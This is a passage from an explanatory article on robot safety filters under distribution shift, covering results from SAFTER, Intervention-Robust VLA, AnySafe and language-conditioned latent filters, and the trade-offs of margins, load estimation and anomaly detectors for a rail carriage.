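On the real Go2, each method had 30 attempts per layout. SAFTER succeeded in 22 on the first layout and 23 on the second. The best alternative succeeded in 19 on the first, a difference that could be due to chance, but only 5 on the second. SAFTER's successful runs on the medium-shift layout were slower, averaging 28 seconds against 25 with the present-clearance filter. SAFTER also failed to reach the goal in about one attempt in four, so the robot still needs a hardware stop and a clear space around it.

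### When the filter causes the shift

A filter can itself put the robot in unfamiliar conditions. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem in *vision-language-action models*, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Such models usually learn by imitating human demonstrations rather than by trial and error. If every demonstration moves the hand straight to the target, the model has no examples of what to do when the hand is half a metre to the left of that path.

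A Franka arm had to put a sponge in a basket and close a drawer, always with an obstacle in the direct path. The filter enclosed the hand and the obstacle in separate ellipsoids (stretched spheres) and changed the model's commands just enough to keep the ellipsoids apart. The researchers tested two models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.5, with 20 attempts for each combination. In this table, an attempt counts as a success if the arm completed the task, even if it hit the obstacle.

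| Demonstrations | Filter | Collision-free | π0.5: sponge, drawer | GR00T: sponge, drawer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct paths | Off | 0% | 30%, 45% | 35%, 70% |
| Direct paths | On | 100% | 5%, 5% | 40%, 40% |
| Varied paths, no obstacle in the way | On | 100% | 65%, 75% | 75%, 70% |
| Paths around obstacles | On | 100% | 75%, 90% | 75%, 90% |

The filter worked as intended in every trial, but π0.5's successes fell from 15 in 40 attempts to 2. When the filter pushed the arm sideways, the cameras showed views that no demonstration contained, and the model's next commands were unreliable. GR00T's fall from 21 successes to 16 could be due to chance.

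More varied demonstrations restored most of the lost performance. Every version used 50 basic demonstrations and 150 more, so the gain came from variety rather than extra data. Demonstrators did not have to anticipate the obstacle, because curved paths and paths offset to the left or right worked nearly as well as real detours. With only 50 additional demonstrations, π0.5 still put the sponge in the basket 50% to 60% of the time, compared with 5% for direct paths.

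Huang and colleagues give a simple argument for why this works. Let p₀ be the mix of situations in the direct demonstrations, p_ν the mix in the varied ones and p_S the mix that the robot meets with the filter on. If a fraction β of the demonstrations is varied, the training data has the mix

(1 − β)p₀ + βp_ν

If p_ν is closer to p_S than p₀ is, then adding any amount of varied data brings the whole mix closer to p_S. This condition is more useful as a goal than as a test, because nobody knows p_S when collecting the demonstrations. The argument also treats p_S as fixed, but a retrained model moves differently and so meets different situations.

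π0.5 still needed the filter after training on the varied demonstrations. Without it, the arm avoided the obstacle in the sponge task in 80% of attempts after training on varied paths and 65% after training on detours. With unfamiliar obstacles, these figures fell to 50% and 35%. With the filter on, the arm avoided unfamiliar obstacles every time, probably because the filter locates them with a depth camera and doesn't depend on the demonstrations. However, the filter protects only the hand, so an elbow could still hit something while the hand goes around it.

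Here the filter's side effect was only a failed task. It could be worse on a robot that has to keep its balance or is carrying something sharp, because the unreliable command that follows a correction might break a limit the filter doesn't check.

### Limits that change after training

All the filters described so far enforce limits chosen before training, but a household robot may have to avoid a vase today and a laptop tomorrow. A *latent* filter is one attempt to deal with this. It works on a neural network's compressed description of the camera image instead of measured positions, and in some versions the user can name or show a new limit while the robot is in use.

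*AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user specify a limit with a picture of the situation to avoid, such as objects in a certain part of a table. The filter trains on imagined experience from a *world model*, a network that predicts how the compressed description will change after each action. During training, any image in the world model's data can serve as the forbidden one, so the filter learns to handle many limits and to interpolate between them.

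AnySafe was first tested on a simulated car that could steer but not slow down. From 250 starting positions in which a collision was avoidable, the filter's fallback policy avoided one 92.4% of the time, about the same as a latent filter trained for a single fixed limit (90.8%). A Franka arm then swept small objects across a table with a brush. In 30 replayed sweeps towards various forbidden regions, the objects came too close less than 2% of the time. AnySafe was also compared with three fixed filters, each trained for one region. When the forbidden region lay between two of these regions, only AnySafe detected the danger.

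This flexibility is useful, but Agrawal and colleagues state that AnySafe adapts only to images the world model saw in training. They leave unseen limits as an open problem. A region between two familiar regions is new to the fixed filters but not to AnySafe.

The filter counts a scene as a violation when its similarity to the forbidden picture passes a threshold. The team sets this threshold by *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that uses labelled examples to pick a threshold at which the filter recognises at least a chosen share of violations, 90% in the main sweeping test. The guarantee assumes that new scenes resemble the labelled ones, and a distribution shift undermines that assumption. It also covers only the similarity measure, not the learned prediction of whether the robot can still avoid the region.

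*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) tested limits written in words, such as "avoid the milk box". The filter used the model π0.5's internal representation of the images, the instruction and the arm's position, in the hope that the model's broad training would let it recognise new objects. All the tests were in simulation.

The filter was weak even with familiar objects. In a grasping task, the robot hit a forbidden object in 76% of episodes without the filter and 46% with it. In a wiping task, the figures were 84% and 72%. The researchers then placed two objects in each scene, named one as forbidden and steered the arm towards each in turn. A good filter blocks contact only with the forbidden object.

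| Task | Objects | Hit the forbidden object | Touched the permitted object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasping | Familiar | 26% | 74% |
| Grasping | New | 52% | 60% |
| Wiping | Familiar | 38% | 56% |
| Wiping | New | 56% | 70% |

With new objects in the grasping task, the filter hardly distinguished between the two. In the wiping task, it intervened less with both objects, so the higher rate of permitted contact doesn't show that the filter was more accurate.

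Limits on the order of actions carried over better. In a stacking task, the instruction named the block to pick up next. With three blocks, the robot picked up only correct ones in about 80% of episodes, whether or not the filter had seen the colours before. This fell to 72% when two of the blocks had new shapes as well as new colours, and to 64% when the instruction also called a cylinder a cube. That last case has no right answer, since a filter might reasonably reject an instruction that doesn't match the scene. With four blocks, new colours cut the success rate from 64% to 44%.

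For now, a latent filter seems reasonable as an extra safeguard for limits that are hard to measure, such as avoiding a spill. A sensor and a fixed threshold are much more dependable when the limit is a distance or a force.

### What the remedies cost and miss

The most common precaution is to vary the simulator, giving each training episode a different mass, friction or delay, so that the real robot looks like one more variation. If the carriage's policy receives only position and speed, it cannot distinguish a 5 kg carriage from a 10 kg one, so it must always brake for the heavier one, starting 0.31 m before the target instead of 0.185 m. Giving it the last few commands and speeds as well would let it infer the load, because a heavy carriage accelerates more slowly.

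The other difficulty is that the cost budget limits only the average number of violations across episodes. Suppose 1% of simulated episodes include the box, and the policy crosses the threshold only in those, once in each. It averages 0.01 violations per episode, so a cost budget of 0.01 permits it. Once somebody bolts on the box, the policy crosses the threshold on every trip. A designer can reduce this problem by making heavy loads common in training or by checking the limit separately for each load. Varying the training conditions does not cover a change that nobody thought to include, such as the clamp on the rail.

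Wider margins need no training and protect against several changes at once, whatever their cause. To stop the loaded carriage from full speed, the thresholds have to move in to ±0.69 m, or they can stay at ±0.80 m if the drive limits the speed to 0.78 m/s. Either change restricts the carriage on every trip, with or without the box. The engineer also has to decide in advance the heaviest load to allow for. With a total mass of 20 kg, the stopping distance is 0.56 m, so the thresholds would have to be at ±0.44 m.

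If the robot estimates its load while running, the controller doesn't always have to assume the worst case. The motor pushes with 20 N, so if the carriage gains 0.2 m/s in the first 0.1 seconds, its acceleration is 2 m/s² and its mass is 10 kg. But speed readings are noisy. If that gain could be wrong by 0.04 m/s, the mass could be anything from 8.3 to 12.5 kg. A cautious controller has to use the heaviest value, which gives a stopping distance of 0.37 m and thresholds at ±0.63 m, leaving less usable rail than planning for 10 kg would.

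Some quantities are even harder to estimate. Accelerating the carriage shows how much mass the motor is moving, but not whether the spring-applied brake has worn. Friction is a similar problem for a walking robot. A step without slipping shows only that the floor had enough grip for that step, and the robot finds the limit when a foot slips.

A detector of unfamiliar states compares what the robot senses with its training data and raises an alarm when the two differ too much. SEVI's recovery policy, which also takes over when its safety critic has too little similar data, suggests that this can help. It would not help the carriage much, because a position of 0.80 m and a speed of 1 m/s are both familiar and don't show that the box is there. Comparing predicted with actual motion works better, because the carriage gains speed only half as fast as predicted as soon as it starts moving. An alarm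 raised only when the carriage is braking near the end of the rail comes too late.

False alarms limit how sensitive such a detector can be. One that wrongly flags 0.1% of steps would interrupt a robot running at 50 steps a second about every 20 seconds. General vision-language models, which answer questions about images, are not an easy substitute. Tabbara and colleagues tested whether eleven of them could tell from pictures of a robot at work if it was violating a written limit. The most accurate overall, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, detected 56.4% of the violations and wrongly flagged 4.8% of the safe scenes. RoboBrain2.0-32B detected 85.6% of the violations but wrongly flagged 64.4% of the safe scenes. Models improve quickly, so these figures may become outdated, but even a more accurate model would have to respond within a fraction of a second to stop a moving arm.

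The robot also needs a safe way to respond to an alarm. The carriage can brake early and stay stopped until someone checks it. Cutting the power to a humanoid in mid-stride makes it fall, and a learned stop policy may be just as untrained for the new conditions as the policy it replaces.

For the carriage, a sensible arrangement is to set the hardware threshold for the heaviest permitted load and let the software use its estimate only to brake earlier than that threshold requires. An error in the estimate may then reduce how much of the rail the carriage can use, but it cannot send the carriage into the end stop. Someone should also repeat the two-speed stopping test whenever the load, the brakes or the top speed changes. With the box attached, the carriage would stop from 0.5 m/s in about 0.09 m instead of 0.06 m, a difference that is easy to spot while the carriage is still in the middle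 of the rail.
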